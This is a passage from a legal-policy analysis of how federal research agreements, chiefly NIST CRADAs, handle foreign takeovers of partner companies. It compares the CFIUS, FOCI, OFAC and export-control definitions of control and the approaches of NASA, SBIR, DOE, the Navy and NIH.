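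The exception creates a problem for the foreign-control clause, Article 8.2, which applies when control of the Collaborator passes to a foreign company. If the sensor company sells its business to the foreign manufacturer, the manufacturer becomes the Collaborator in its place. Neither company's shareholders have changed, so on a literal reading no control has passed to anyone, even though NIST's research partner is now a foreign company.

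NIST could argue that this defeats the purpose of the clause, and a court might agree. Giving thirty days' notice would be simpler. Still, it is odd that the template requires consent for many harmless transfers but not for this one.

Under the AI consortium agreement, NIST can use the clause if a foreign buyer acquires the member's shares, and can withhold its consent to the transfer if the buyer acquires the business instead.

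### What each side keeps

Under the 2018 template, the articles on confidential information, intellectual property, licensing and liability continue after termination, as do shorter terms on the use of names and on export rules. The liability article may be an unpleasant surprise for a new owner, because the company must still compensate the government for claims that arise from the company's use of NIST's research. The 2009 list of continuing terms did not include the promise to follow export rules, though export law would bind the company anyway.

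**Equipment and materials.** Each side gets back the equipment it lent, at its own expense and risk, "as soon as practical". NIST must also return or destroy the materials the company provided. The equipment article is not on the list of continuing terms, but most of it begins to matter on termination, so it would be pointless if it stopped applying then.

The template has no matching rule for materials that NIST gave the company, such as reference samples. The food-testing agreement, by contrast, requires the member to return, destroy or otherwise dispose of NIST's materials as the two sides agree.

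**Confidential information.** This article protects the company's secrets from disclosure by NIST. NIST must therefore keep protecting them even after a foreign buyer takes over the company. NIST gets no equivalent protection for what it told the company. It is also unclear whether NIST must return confidential documents, because the duty to return or destroy "material" appears in the article on equipment and may cover only physical items.

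**Project data.** The company keeps the data and may still use it for its own purposes. The duty to exchange data also appears to continue, because the article on intellectual property survives termination in full and includes the promise to exchange all data from the project. If NIST had recorded six weeks of measurements and not yet sent them when it terminated the agreement on 1 July, the foreign-owned sensor company could ask for them.

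Nothing in the template ends the duty to exchange when the research ends. NIST might argue that the duty ended then because it is part of the research, which would be a sensible rule. NIST would also still have to give the company thirty days to review any paper that discloses project data before publishing it.

**The government's licence.** The government's right to use inventions from the project is irrevocable, so neither the takeover nor the termination affects it.

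The company gets no licence option on inventions that NIST conceives after termination. It keeps its option on inventions conceived while the agreement was in effect, and the time limit for using that option starts only when one side tells the other that it plans to file a full patent application.

Suppose that in May 2026, a few weeks before the sale completes, a NIST scientist invents a better way to correct the sensor's drift. NIST terminates the agreement on 1 July because it does not want to work with the new owner. On 15 January 2027 it tells the company that it intends to file for a patent. The company has until 15 April to take up its option, and if it does so that day, the two sides have until 15 October to agree on a licence. If both agree to the three-month extension, they could still be negotiating on 15 January 2028, more than eighteen months after the termination.

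NIST must still negotiate after termination, but it does not have to accept the company's proposed terms. The template has no sentence that cancels the option if a foreign entity takes over the company, so an agency that wanted to avoid negotiating in that case would need to add one.

The terms missing from the list cause some smaller problems. The list omits the duty to report changes in ownership, so the company could change hands again during those eighteen months without having to tell NIST. It also omits the restriction on transferring rights, so it is unclear whether the company could pass its unused option to its new parent, although NIST would find out when the parent tried to use it. These gaps could cause many disputes, and the procedure for settling disputes is also missing from the list.

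The consortium agreements for cybersecurity and food testing have no list of continuing terms. In most respects this matters less than it would in an ordinary CRADA, because members do not exchange confidential business information with NIST under these agreements and any inventions go into the public domain.

Under the food-testing agreement, a member promises not to disclose the consortium's collective results to any outsider until NIST first publishes them. A new foreign parent is legally a separate company, so this appears to stop the member from passing unpublished results to its own owner. The template for ordinary CRADAs has no such promise. Whether the promise survives termination could matter a good deal, because if it didn't, NIST would be freeing the company to share those results just as it came under foreign control. The better reading is probably that the promise lasts until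 publication, since that is the end date the agreement gives, but NIST could have removed the doubt with one more sentence.

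## How foreign control is measured

If a foreign fund bought 30 percent of a NIST partner and took a seat on its board, NIST and the company could easily disagree about whether the company was now under foreign control. Neither the contract nor the 1986 act would settle the question, so their lawyers would probably rely on definitions that other parts of the government wrote for other purposes. Some of those definitions depend on what a foreign investor has the power to decide, however small its stake, while others depend on whether the stake reaches a set percentage, usually about half. The same investment can therefore count as foreign control under one definition and not under another.

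Since NIST can always end the agreement with ordinary notice instead, the definition may matter more to the partner, which has to fill in Appendix A correctly and keep it up to date.

### Power over important matters

CFIUS uses the most detailed definition, which appears in the Code of Federal Regulations as *§ 800.208 Control*. It defines control as the power "to determine, direct, or decide important matters" affecting a company, even if that power is indirect or the investor has never used it. The definition sets no percentage threshold. An investor can have control through majority ownership, a "dominant minority" of the votes, board seats, a special share, contracts, an informal arrangement with other investors to act together, or "other means".

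The regulation lists ten important matters:

- selling, leasing, mortgaging or otherwise transferring the company's principal assets
- reorganising, merging or dissolving the company
- closing, moving or substantially changing its production, operational or research facilities
- major spending, issues of shares or debt, dividends and the operating budget
- choosing new lines of business
- entering into, ending or failing to fulfil significant contracts
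- policies on the company's non-public technical, financial or other proprietary information
- appointing or dismissing officers and senior managers
- appointing or dismissing employees who have access to sensitive technology or classified government information
- changing the company's founding documents on any of these matters.

Other matters of similar importance also count. Several items on the list are close to what would worry a government laboratory, especially those covering proprietary information and staff with access to sensitive technology. An investor with power over these two areas could gain access to the results of joint research without running the rest of the business.

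Minority investors usually negotiate some rights to stop the majority from cheating them, and CFIUS does not treat six of these as control in themselves. Three let an investor block a sale of substantially all the company's assets or a voluntary bankruptcy, block contracts between the company and its majority investors, and block the company from guaranteeing those investors' debts. The other three let an investor buy more shares to keep its percentage from shrinking, protect the existing rights of its class of shares, and stop changes to the founding documents that would undo any of these protections. CFIUS decides case by case whether other protections amount to control.

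In the official examples, an investor's rights can matter more than the size of its stake. An investor with 7 percent of the votes controls a company if it can also terminate the company's significant contracts. An investor with 9 percent has control if it can veto important matters, including the dismissal of senior executives. An investor with 13 percent and one of seven board seats does not have control if its only other rights are the listed protections. An investor with 20 percent does not have control if it has irrevocably agreed to stay passive.

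CFIUS also considers whether investors are connected. In one example, five unrelated foreign investors together hold half of a company's votes. They control the company if they have an informal arrangement to vote as a bloc, but not if they have no arrangement. CFIUS also takes into account whether the same foreign government controls several of the investors.

### Access to secrets

*§ 2004.34 Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets the government-wide test. A foreign interest's power over a company's management or operations counts as FOCI only if it could expose classified information or harm a classified contract. That power can come from shares, contracts or similar means, or from the ability to "control or influence" the choice of even one board member.

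The agency responsible for the company's clearance then weighs a set of factors together:

- any record of espionage against American targets
- any record of transferring technology without authorisation
- how well the company has complied with American laws and contracts
- how sensitive the information is
- the source, nature and extent of the foreign involvement, including whether the stake is a majority or a minority and who owns each parent company up the chain
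- security agreements between the United States and the country concerned
- whether a foreign government owns or controls any part of the company
- anything else that gives a foreign interest the ability to control or influence it.

Defense Department contractors come under a parallel rule, 32 CFR 117.11. Its factors are much the same, judging by the list in *Foreign Ownership, Control or Influence*, a page from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which reviews these contractors. The list refers to a "substantial minority" position and also includes earlier relationships between the company and the foreign investor.

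Several of these factors are unrelated to how much power the investor has. A Canadian pension fund and a Chinese state fund could hold the same shares and rights, and officials might find only the Chinese fund a serious problem. That distinction makes sense when deciding who should see secrets, but it makes FOCI a poor definition of control for NIST's clause, which applies regardless of the buyer's country.

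Officials choose a remedy for FOCI partly by how much control the foreign owner has. If the owner cannot elect a director, a board resolution excluding it from classified information may be enough. If it is entitled to a board seat but Americans still control the company, the company can sign a security control agreement and add an outside director with a clearance. An owner that effectively controls the company needs a stricter arrangement. It may keep a minority of the board under a special security agreement, or give its votes to government-approved American citizens under a proxy agreement or voting trust.

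Under the regulation, proxy agreements and voting trusts can negate foreign control altogether. This could matter under the NIST clause. If a foreign group bought all of a NIST partner's shares but never had the right to vote them, the partner could reasonably say that control had not passed to the group.

### The disclosure form

Companies give officials the facts for a FOCI decision on Standard Form 328, the Department of Defense's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2025). It has nine questions, and a company must give details and documents for every "yes":

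1. Do foreign persons own 5 percent or more of any class of its shares?
2. Does it own 10 percent or more of a foreign business?
3. Does it have foreign directors or managers?
4. Can any foreign person control its board appointments or direct any of its decisions?
5. Does it have contracts or other arrangements with foreign persons?
6. Does it owe them money?
7. Did it get 5 percent or more of its income from one foreign person last year, or 15 percent or more from all of them together?
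8. Do its managers hold positions with foreign persons or represent them?
9. Could foreign persons control or influence it in some other way that puts government information or contracts at risk?

The percentage thresholds determine what a company has to report. A company with a 6 percent foreign stake has more to report, but that stake alone does not place it under foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI).

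The form covers much more than share ownership. A company must report debt to an American lender that a foreign person owns or controls. It must state what share of the company a foreign lender would get by converting its loan into stock, and whether any loan terms let outsiders take over its operations. It must also identify foreign suppliers whose products it uses in government work. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *New More Comprehensive Standard Form SF 328*, the 2025 revision made the first major changes to the form in recent memory and greatly expanded the instructions.

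On NIST's Appendix A, a partner ticks a box stating its own conclusion about foreign control, whereas a company filling in Standard Form 328 supplies facts from which officials draw the conclusion. The longer Standard Form 328 is better for detecting control, but it is a lot of work for a forty-person sensor company. The Defense Department estimates that it takes 100 minutes on average, which seems low for any company with several funds among its shareholders.

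In May 2026 the Defense Department proposed requiring the form for unclassified contracts and subcontracts, with a threshold of $5 million (*Mitigating Risks Related to Foreign Ownership, Control, or Influence*, Federal Register, 2026). The law firm Pillsbury put the number of affected organisations at more than 37,000, nearly twenty times as many as before. The proposal drew 36 public comments. It covers defence contracts, so it would not change what NIST's research partners have to disclose.

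### Percentages

Other rules use a numerical threshold instead of this kind of judgement. In April 2026 the Commerce Department invited groups of companies to propose packages of American AI technology, from chips to applications, for the government to promote abroad. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) bars a group from including any company that a "country of concern", or one of its companies or nationals, owns or controls through a majority of either the votes or the equity.

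The department set a stricter test for whoever owns the intellectual property in an AI model. The owner must be at least 51 percent "owned and controlled" by American persons or companies, so too much investment from allied countries can also disqualify it. The ban on ownership or control by a country of concern leaves out the word "majority", which suggests that a smaller stake could disqualify the owner. The department can make exceptions to the model test in the national interest. Some open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, can qualify through an American company that deploys and supports them. The notice does not explain how to count shares held through a chain of companies.

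In September 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*, usually called the affiliates rule. The bureau runs export controls and keeps the Entity List, which names organisations that American exporters generally need a licence to supply. Before the rule, a listed company could set up a legally separate subsidiary, which exporters could supply until the bureau listed it too. The rule extends the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed organisations together own 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly.

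In the bureau's example, listed Company A owns 35 percent of Company C and listed Company B owns 15 percent, for a total of 50 percent, so the restrictions apply to C. If C owns half of Company D, they also apply to D, even though A and B together have only a 25 percent economic interest in it, because ownership is counted separately at each level. Kharon, a company that sells data for sanctions screening, notes that the rule does not cover American companies, whoever owns them. It therefore would not apply to a foreign-owned AI developer in San Francisco.

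The rule was in force for about six weeks before the bureau suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, as part of a trade deal with China. Egan, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, warned that it would return automatically unless the bureau acted. A few days before the deadline, the bureau extended the suspension until 10 January 2027 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

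The bureau copied the counting method from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs financial sanctions, so the method is older than the rule and does not depend on it. OFAC (2014) defines a sanctioned person's indirect ownership as shares held through companies in which sanctioned persons own at least half.

Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused to serve companies if firms headquartered in unsupported regions own more than 50 percent of them, directly or indirectly, as The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* reported. Anthropic already barred use of its products in those regions, which include China, but companies from there kept getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere, according to its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). Anthropic's reason was that the law in such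 countries can force companies to share data or help intelligence services, wherever they operate.

Anthropic, a frontier developer, uses majority ownership as a stand-in for control in its sales policy, presumably because a sales department can check ownership. A stake of exactly half is acceptable under this policy but not under the affiliates rule. The policy does not restrict who may invest in Anthropic, and no court would treat it as a legal definition.

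### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a foreign state has a stake in an American AI developer through a fund and a separate investment company. The state owns 60 percent of the fund, which holds 30 percent of the developer's shares. It owns all of the investment company, which holds another 22 percent. Americans with no connection to the state own the other 40 percent of the fund and the other 48 percent of the developer. Every share has one vote.

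One method is to multiply down the chain:

60% × 30% = 18%, and 18% + 22% = **40%**

The OFAC method is to count the whole stake of any company in which the state owns at least half:

30% + 22% = **52%**

Multiplication measures the state's economic interest. If the developer paid out $100 million in dividends and the fund passed its share on, $40 million would reach the state. But the fund's American investors cannot separately cast 40 percent of the fund's votes. If the state runs the fund, it directs the fund's entire 30 percent, so 52 percent is the better measure of the state's voting power.

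Under the OFAC method, though, the total can drop sharply when a stake in an intermediary falls below 50 percent. If the state reduced its stake in the fund from 60 to 49 percent, the fund's shares would no longer count, and the total would fall from 52 to 22 percent. Multiplying the stakes would give 36.7 percent, down only slightly from 40. The state might still dominate the fund with 49 percent, particularly if the other investors were small.

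Suppose the developer also gives the state's investment company a veto over who becomes chief executive. No shares change hands, so the percentages stay the same. The table shows the probable result of each test, ignoring the test's limits on which companies and countries are covered.

| Test | Without the veto | With the veto |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of shares, multiplying down the chain | Not met, 40% | Not met, 40% |
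| Affiliates rule or OFAC method, 50% or more | Met, 52% | Met, 52% |
| AI exports notice, majority test | Depends on the counting method | Depends on the counting method |
| Anthropic's customer rule, more than 50% | Depends on the counting method | Depends on the counting method |
| CFIUS definition | Met if the state runs the fund, otherwise uncertain | Almost certainly met |
| FOCI | Probably met | Almost certainly met |

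The exports notice requires model owners to be at least 51 percent American-owned, and the result again depends on how the fund is counted. If the ownership shares are multiplied through the fund, the developer is 60 percent American and passes. If the fund counts as wholly foreign, the American share is 48 percent and the developer fails. Even at 60 percent, the veto could disqualify the developer, because Americans must control the company as well as own it.

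Without the veto, the CFIUS result depends on who controls the fund. Many investment funds are partnerships in which the investors supply nearly all the money and a manager, the general partner, makes the decisions. In one of the regulation's examples, two investors each hold 49 percent of such a partnership, and the general partner holds 2 percent but is the only one with control. If each investor can veto major investments and choose the fund's representatives on company boards, all three have control.

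If the state is an ordinary investor in an independently managed fund, it may have no say over the fund's 30 percent, and its own voting power is only 22 percent. The 52 percent figure would then greatly overstate its control. This hardly matters if the state has the veto, because CFIUS lists appointing officers as an important matter, and in the official example an investor with 9 percent and comparable rights has control.

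*904.7101 Definitions*, in the Energy Department's contracting rules, covers only control by foreign governments. A government effectively owns or controls a bidder if it can, by any means, "control or influence" the appointment of the bidder's officers or directors. The veto would clearly meet this definition.

### What percentages miss

A foreign state could have considerable power over the developer without owning any of it. Suppose a state-owned bank lends the developer $5 billion, on terms that let the bank take over operations if the developer misses a payment. Under every percentage test, the state's stake is zero until the bank takes shares. But if the developer were in financial trouble, it might consult the bank before most large decisions.

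Contracts can have the same effect. In the CFIUS example, the investor holds 7 percent and can terminate the company's significant contracts. The developer might also depend on one foreign-owned supplier. If that supplier were a cloud company providing nearly all the computing power the developer uses to train models, the threat of losing it would probably influence management more than a 10 percent shareholder could.

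FOCI officials regard foreign debt and foreign income as routes to influence. Their remedies include changing or ending loan agreements, eliminating "problem debt" and reducing the company's income from foreign sources. The CFIUS definition of control explicitly covers contracts, but dependence on a supplier is harder to classify, because a supplier that can ruin a company has enormous bargaining power but can't necessarily make decisions for it.

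Ownership percentages can also overstate foreign control, as when a foreign majority shareholder has given its votes to American proxy holders and so does not run the company.

Officials use percentages because thousands of businesses can apply them on their own. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose 50 percent largely because exporters already checked for that level of ownership under OFAC's rule. But it also expects exporters to treat a significant minority stake, or overlapping board members, as a warning sign that calls for more checks. The bureau can individually list a company that falls below the threshold, and it asked the public whether the threshold should be lower.

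### What open-ended tests cost

Under an open-ended test, a company may not know whether it is under foreign control until an official decides. In an undated guide to CFIUS, Pillsbury wrote that the committee's approach "eschews bright lines" and that the amount of control that makes a company foreign is "not well defined". An investor with a 15 percent stake, a board seat and a right to approve the annual budget might or might not have control. The official examples and the six safe protections help, but investment agreements often contain rights that neither includes.

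This uncertainty is tolerable for CFIUS and FOCI because an official body applies each definition. CFIUS can examine a deal and give the parties an answer. In a FOCI case, the agency collects documents, negotiates remedies and tells the company how to appeal. A cleared company that comes under FOCI can usually keep its clearance during good-faith negotiations. If a court or NIST borrowed one of these definitions for a CRADA, it would not get the procedure that goes with it, and a partner would have to work out for itself whether it had to report a new investor's veto within thirty days.

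### Finding the owners behind a fund

Every test depends on knowing who the owners are, and a list of shareholders often doesn't show this. Brokers commonly hold listed shares in their own names for clients, and a private company's largest shareholder may be a fund that does not publish the names of its investors. Officials look for the beneficial owner, which Standard Form 328 defines as the true owner, with the power to direct how the shares are voted or sold.

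In practice they ask the company for a chart of every entity above it, showing both ownership and control where the two differ, and a list of owners with their citizenship, equity and votes. The company attaches any filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, that identify holders of more than 5 percent of its voting shares. For a trust, it names the beneficiaries, the trustees and the person whose assets funded it. It must also add together holdings by several people from one foreign country, or by affiliated companies, if the total reaches 5 percent. This would cover a government that split its stake among five agencies with 2 percent each.

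For the fund in the worked example, officials would want the partnership agreement as well as the list of investors, because the list would show the state's 60 percent stake but not whether the state can tell the manager what to do.

Documents can also be deliberately misleading. OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) describes how Vladimir Potanin, one of Russia's richest men, transferred a Cypriot company to four Liechtenstein foundations, each with one of his young children as its only beneficiary. On paper Potanin no longer owned the company, but OFAC concluded that he still had an interest in the foundations and stopped them from moving money through American banks.

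OFAC looks for signs such as a transfer to relatives, a price that makes no commercial sense, a needlessly complicated structure, or a sale just before or after the government imposes sanctions. No single sign is decisive. The guidance has no legal force of its own, but the law firm Davis Polk argues that it "erodes the 'bright line'" between ownership and control that OFAC's percentage rule used to provide. That seems right, and the erosion is probably unavoidable, because a strict percentage is easy to evade if officials have to believe the paperwork.

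Two of OFAC's cases involve American investment firms, so they are closer to how foreign money might reach a technology company. GVA Capital, a venture capital firm in San Francisco, managed money for a sanctioned Russian oligarch through his nephew, and OFAC fined it almost $216 million in 2025. IPI Partners, a private equity firm in Chicago, took a sanctioned oligarch's money and kept it invested for four years. In both cases, people at the firm knew where the money came from. A company that such a firm invested in would have seen an American name on its list of shareholders, and could have told NIST in good faith that it had no foreign owner.

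OFAC can issue subpoenas and impose large fines, and it still took years to penalise these firms. A laboratory director has to rely mostly on what the partner discloses. Under the affiliates rule, if an exporter knows that a listed organisation owns part of a customer but cannot find out how much, it may not assume the stake is small. It must resolve the question, apply for a licence or find an exception that applies. An agency could similarly reserve the right to end a research agreement if its partner cannot or will not identify its owners.

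### Which test fits the NIST clause

A court would probably start with the ordinary meaning of "control" and the rest of the agreement. Appendix A has separate boxes for ownership and control, so the two presumably mean different things. Other federal rules also separate them, including the arms-export rules, where the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 120.65 Foreign ownership and foreign control* defines foreign ownership as more than half of the voting shares and defines foreign control separately. A share count therefore cannot be the whole test under the NIST clause, although a foreign company with a majority of the votes would normally have control in any sense.

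The definition of control used by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is the closest match to NIST's clause. It deals with foreign control of American businesses and, like the clause, covers both direct and indirect power. The standard for foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI) is too broad, because NIST's clause does not mention influence.

The company would have some reasonable counterarguments. CFIUS uses a broad definition to decide which investments it may review, and most people would want stronger grounds for ending a contract than for reviewing a deal. NIST could have referred to the CFIUS definition in its template but did not. Courts also tend to read an unclear term against the side that wrote it.

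In the worked example, NIST would have a strong case if the state ran the fund, because the state could then outvote everyone else. If the state had only its 22 percent and the veto, the case would be much weaker, because the state could reject candidates for chief executive but not install one. CFIUS treats that kind of blocking power as control, but a judge reading the word in its ordinary sense might not.

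NIST could remove most of this doubt by adding to the template a sentence that adopts the CFIUS definition. The clause would then cover some small venture investments that NIST does not want to act on, but this would do little harm because the clause never requires NIST to terminate.

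## How other agencies' agreements deal with foreign takeovers

NIST's clause lets the agency end the research in response to a foreign takeover, but other agencies handle takeovers differently. NASA expects notice before a sale so that it can try to negotiate. Agencies that fund small businesses can demand their money back. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) uses a model agreement with no term on foreign ownership.

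These differences partly reflect what each agency gives its partners. An agency that has funded a company's research can seek repayment, but a laboratory pays its CRADA partner nothing. Other transaction agreements, such as those used by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), are hard to compare because officials negotiate their terms case by case.

### Notice before a sale

NASA wrote its clause in July 2002 for the cooperative agreements through which it funds commercial firms. *Restrictions on Sale or Transfer of Technology to Foreign Firms or Institutions* (2002) requires the company to give timely written notice of any proposed transfer of technology developed in the project, and it counts "a sale of the company" as a transfer. If NASA decides that the transfer could harm national security or "the establishment of a robust United States industry", NASA and the company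 must "jointly endeavor to find alternatives" that would avoid or reduce the harm.

Under the NIST template, the sensor company could wait until 1 July to report a sale completed on 1 June. Because NASA's clause uses the word "proposed", the company would have to notify NASA before 1 June, probably around the time the owners signed the contract in March. NASA could then suggest, for instance, that the company sell the NASA-funded technology to an American manufacturer and the rest to the foreign buyer.

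But the clause does not let NASA block a sale. It has no waiting period and no penalty if the talks fail, so a seller could give notice, meet with NASA a few times and complete the sale on schedule.

The clause applies when a company sells the technology instead of its shares, which the NIST template handles badly. But it may not cover a foreign fund that buys 30 percent of the shares and a veto over the chief executive, because the fund has not obviously bought the company, even though it would have control under the CFIUS definition. The clause might also not cover a sale in the first weeks of a project, because the company would not yet have developed any technology to transfer.

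However, the clause treats ordinary sales of products and components as transfers. Read literally, it would require the sensor company to write to NASA before shipping one improved sensor to a customer in Toronto. NASA is unlikely to want notice of every such sale, and companies that get used to ignoring the requirement for routine sales may forget it for an important one.

The clause was a regulation, section 1274.915 of title 14 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2008), until NASA removed that whole part of the code on 15 January 2021. In *Cooperative Agreements With Commercial Firms* (2020), NASA said the same information was available elsewhere, including in its grants manual, and called the change nonsubstantive. That seems right for this clause, because NASA (2024) repeated it almost word for word as section 3.6 of its standard award terms.

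The move made the clause easier to change, since NASA can revise its award terms without amending a regulation. NASA lists newer editions from March 2025 and January 2026, so a company's duties depend on the edition attached to its award.

The January 2026 edition also gave NASA more leverage in negotiations. According to the University of Maine's *NASA Updates Grant & Cooperative Agreement Terms and Conditions (GCAT)* (2026), NASA clarified and strengthened its power to suspend or terminate an award that no longer advances agency priorities or, for certain awards, the national interest. NASA could easily apply that power to a worrying foreign takeover, so a company that refuses to consider alternatives risks losing its funding, although the clause on foreign transfers does not mention that possibility.

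### Repayment

Large federal research agencies must reserve part of their outside research budgets for small companies. They do this mainly through the Small Business Innovation Research programme and a smaller one for joint work with research institutions. Agencies committed about $5 billion through the two programmes in the 2022 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026).

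In the *SBIR and STTR Extension Act of 2022*, Congress added a rule that a company must repay everything it has received from an agency under an award if its ownership changes in a way that the agency "determines poses a risk to national security". The rule also covers changes to the company's structure and any other substantial change in its circumstances, if the agency makes the same finding.

A small-business agency has to find a danger to national security, a judgement NIST can skip because its clause depends on control. The agency does not have to establish that the new owner has control, or is even foreign, so a 10 percent investor could be enough, as could an American buyer with worrying business partners. The agency therefore avoids most of the argument about what control means.

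The 2022 act, unlike the NIST clause, also covers companies that were secretly under foreign control from the start. A company must repay its award if it made a material misstatement that the agency considers a national-security risk. A false answer about a Chinese parent company could well qualify.

Companies must report regularly throughout the award on any change to what they disclosed when they applied. The disclosures are much more detailed than the boxes on NIST's Appendix A. They include:

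- subsidiaries and joint ventures based in or funded by a "country of concern", which means China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or any other country the secretary of state adds
- contracts and financial obligations with companies that a foreign state owns
- the percentage of venture capital from funds whose leaders have certain ties to a country of concern
- technology the company has licensed or sold to a country of concern in the past five years.

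An agency that reads these reports should notice many foreign investments well before they amount to control. But the act does not say how often "regularly" means, and it does not specifically require notice before a sale.

The threat of repayment deters a buyer less as the price of the company rises, so it is weakest for the companies whose technology buyers value most. Suppose the sensor company has received and spent $1.2 million under an award. If the foreign manufacturer is paying $30 million for the company, repayment adds 4 percent to the cost, and the buyer can probably negotiate that off the price. If the company is struggling and worth only $2 million, repayment adds 60 percent and may well prevent the sale.

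Repayment also leaves the technology with the company, because the act does not cancel its patents or require it to return data. A buyer willing to repay the government therefore keeps everything the research produced.

The act also leaves honest companies uncertain, because it sets no minimum stake and no procedure for getting an answer in advance. A founder offered money by a fund in Singapore, for example, cannot be certain how the agency will react. Most such investments are probably safe, and the founder can ask the agency informally, but a small company that has already spent its award would have a lot to lose from a wrong guess.

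The repayment rule is still law. The *Small Business Innovation and Economic Security Act* (2026), approved on 13 April, renewed the programmes until 30 September 2031 after a six-month lapse. The act's research-security section renumbers the rule as 15 U.S.C. 638(g)(18) and (o)(22) without changing its wording. Some lawmakers apparently wanted stronger recovery powers, since another bill in the same Congress had a section called "Strengthening agency recovery authority".

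### Checks before the agreement

The 2026 act made bigger changes to who can get an award. Under the 2022 rules, an agency had to refuse a company if it found both a foreign tie, such as a parent company in China, and a resulting problem, such as a conflict of interest or a risk to national security. Congress removed the second requirement, so an agency must now refuse a company with a parent in a country of concern even if it finds no resulting problem. It must also refuse a company if a security risk connects the company to an organisation on any of eight government lists, including the Entity List.

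These rules cover new awards, but they also affect takeovers. Companies typically get a small first award and then apply for a larger one. If a Chinese group buys a company between the two, the company cannot get the second. For a company that depends on this funding, losing future awards could matter more than repaying an old one. A buyer from a friendly country does not trigger the same automatic refusal.

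The Energy Department also considers foreign control mainly at the start of a relationship. Contractors run most of its laboratories and sign CRADAs on its behalf, under rules in their contracts with the department. *Technology Transfer Mission* (2024), a clause in the contract for Fermilab, the department's particle-physics laboratory near Chicago, requires the laboratory to apply the reciprocity test from the 1986 act when it considers a CRADA partner under foreign control. The clause keeps the test almost unchanged.

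Fermilab may also have to consider foreign control when it licenses or sells rights in its own inventions. This can happen when the laboratory's stricter manufacturing rules do not apply and the recipient will not manufacture substantially in the United States. The laboratory then considers whether the recipient has an American business unit that would bring significant benefits to the country. If the recipient is under foreign control, the laboratory also considers how the foreign government treats American researchers and intellectual property. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the laboratory needs a department official's approval.

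An ownership check at licensing could catch a change that happened after signing, such as in the second year of a project. But the *LBNL Model CRADA*, the sample agreement of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, another Energy Department laboratory, requires the research partner to promise American manufacturing and does not apply the laboratory's general licensing rules to it. The partner can therefore change owners and still take up its option without a new ownership check.

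The department separately requires a laboratory contractor to get a department official's approval before entering into any arrangement to transfer technology that is classified or sensitive under the Atomic Energy Act. The department tries to decide within sixty days whether commercial use would help or harm American security. It can refuse approval, a power that NASA's clause does not provide, but the requirement depends on the technology rather than on who owns the partner. Because approval comes before the agreement, a later takeover does not trigger another review.

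The Navy's technology transfer handbook (Department of the Navy, 2018) contains a standard CRADA and alternative articles that laboratories can use without seeking new approval. One alternative is for partners that are foreign owned, controlled or influenced, and others are for universities, local governments and individuals. The handbook also has a sample security questionnaire, an example of how one laboratory investigates foreign partners, and a sample letter to the US Trade Representative, whom Reagan, in a 1987 order, told agencies to consult about such partners.

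The Navy's approach lets an agency work with a foreign-owned company on suitable terms, when it might otherwise have to choose between the ordinary contract and none. Its test is also broader than NIST's because it includes influence.

A laboratory can only choose an alternative article based on who its partner is at signing, so if foreigners buy an American company two years later, the company's agreement will not contain the article for foreign partners. The laboratory would need either a term that covers a later sale or the company's agreement to an amendment. A right to terminate would help, since a company that wanted to continue the research would have a reason to accept the amendment.

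### CRADAs with no foreign-control clause

Berkeley's sample CRADA does not mention a change of ownership. Either party can end the agreement on ninety days' notice, three times as long as NIST must give. That would be the laboratory's main option if a foreign group bought the sensor company during a project there.

During those ninety days, the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory agreement would still let the laboratory approve the people a company sends to work on site and later ask for their removal. If the new owner replaced the company's engineers with its own, the laboratory could turn them away without ending the research. This is a more precise response than termination, and it may be a better one when the new owner is merely unfamiliar.

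Berkeley also has less to protect. The laboratory conducts these projects as fundamental research, with no restrictions on publication, and does not intend to mark its own results as protected information. It asks partners not to send it export-controlled information. A foreign buyer would mostly get early access to results that Berkeley already planned to publish, so a takeover would be a weak reason to end a project.

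NIH is a harder case because its agreements do involve confidential results. Under the Public Health Service's (2012) model CRADA for NIH, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Food and Drug Administration, a partner must tell the agency within thirty days if the government suspends it or bars it from federal contracts, but doesn't have to report a new owner.

NIH instead relies on general protections. Either side can leave the agreement on sixty days' notice. The partner cannot transfer the agreement to another company without written consent, and both sides agree that the partner's identity is "material" to the work. The partner must also obey export law. These protections do little about a purchase of the partner's shares, because the agreement stays with the same company. Even where consent is required, NIH may not withhold it unreasonably.

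The Public Health Service model does define control, as owning at least half of a company's voting stock or having a right to at least half of its income. It uses the definition to allow sharing, which is almost the opposite of NIST's purpose. A company that controls the partner at any time during the agreement is an "Affiliate", and the partner may share project data and materials with its affiliates if they accept the same duties. A foreign group that buys the partner may therefore receive them from the day of the purchase, provided it accepts those duties.

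Ending the agreement would not immediately stop materials and results from reaching the new owner either. If an NIH CRADA ends early, each side must first give the other enough of the materials made in the project, such as cell lines or samples of an experimental drug, to complete the research plan. The two sides then exchange final reports within four months. These rules make sense when a project ends because of a budget cut, but they are awkward if NIH is ending it to keep the results from a new owner.

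NIH also has a financial reason to hesitate before ending a project over a foreign takeover. A partner that is paying for NIH staff must keep funding them for up to six months if it leaves the agreement, but not if NIH leaves. Ending the project could therefore leave an NIH laboratory short of money for people it has hired.

There is a reasonable case for the NIH approach. Many of the world's largest drug companies are foreign, and a drug company that buys a small American firm usually wants to finish developing its product, which is what NIH wants too. NIH researchers also expect to publish. The case is weaker for research on dangerous pathogens, because sixty days is a long time when the know-how could be used to cause harm.

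### What protects results that already exist

Termination only stops further work, whether under NIST's clause or through ordinary notice from Berkeley or NIH. A demand for repayment does not by itself stop the work, although an agency that made one would presumably also stop paying.

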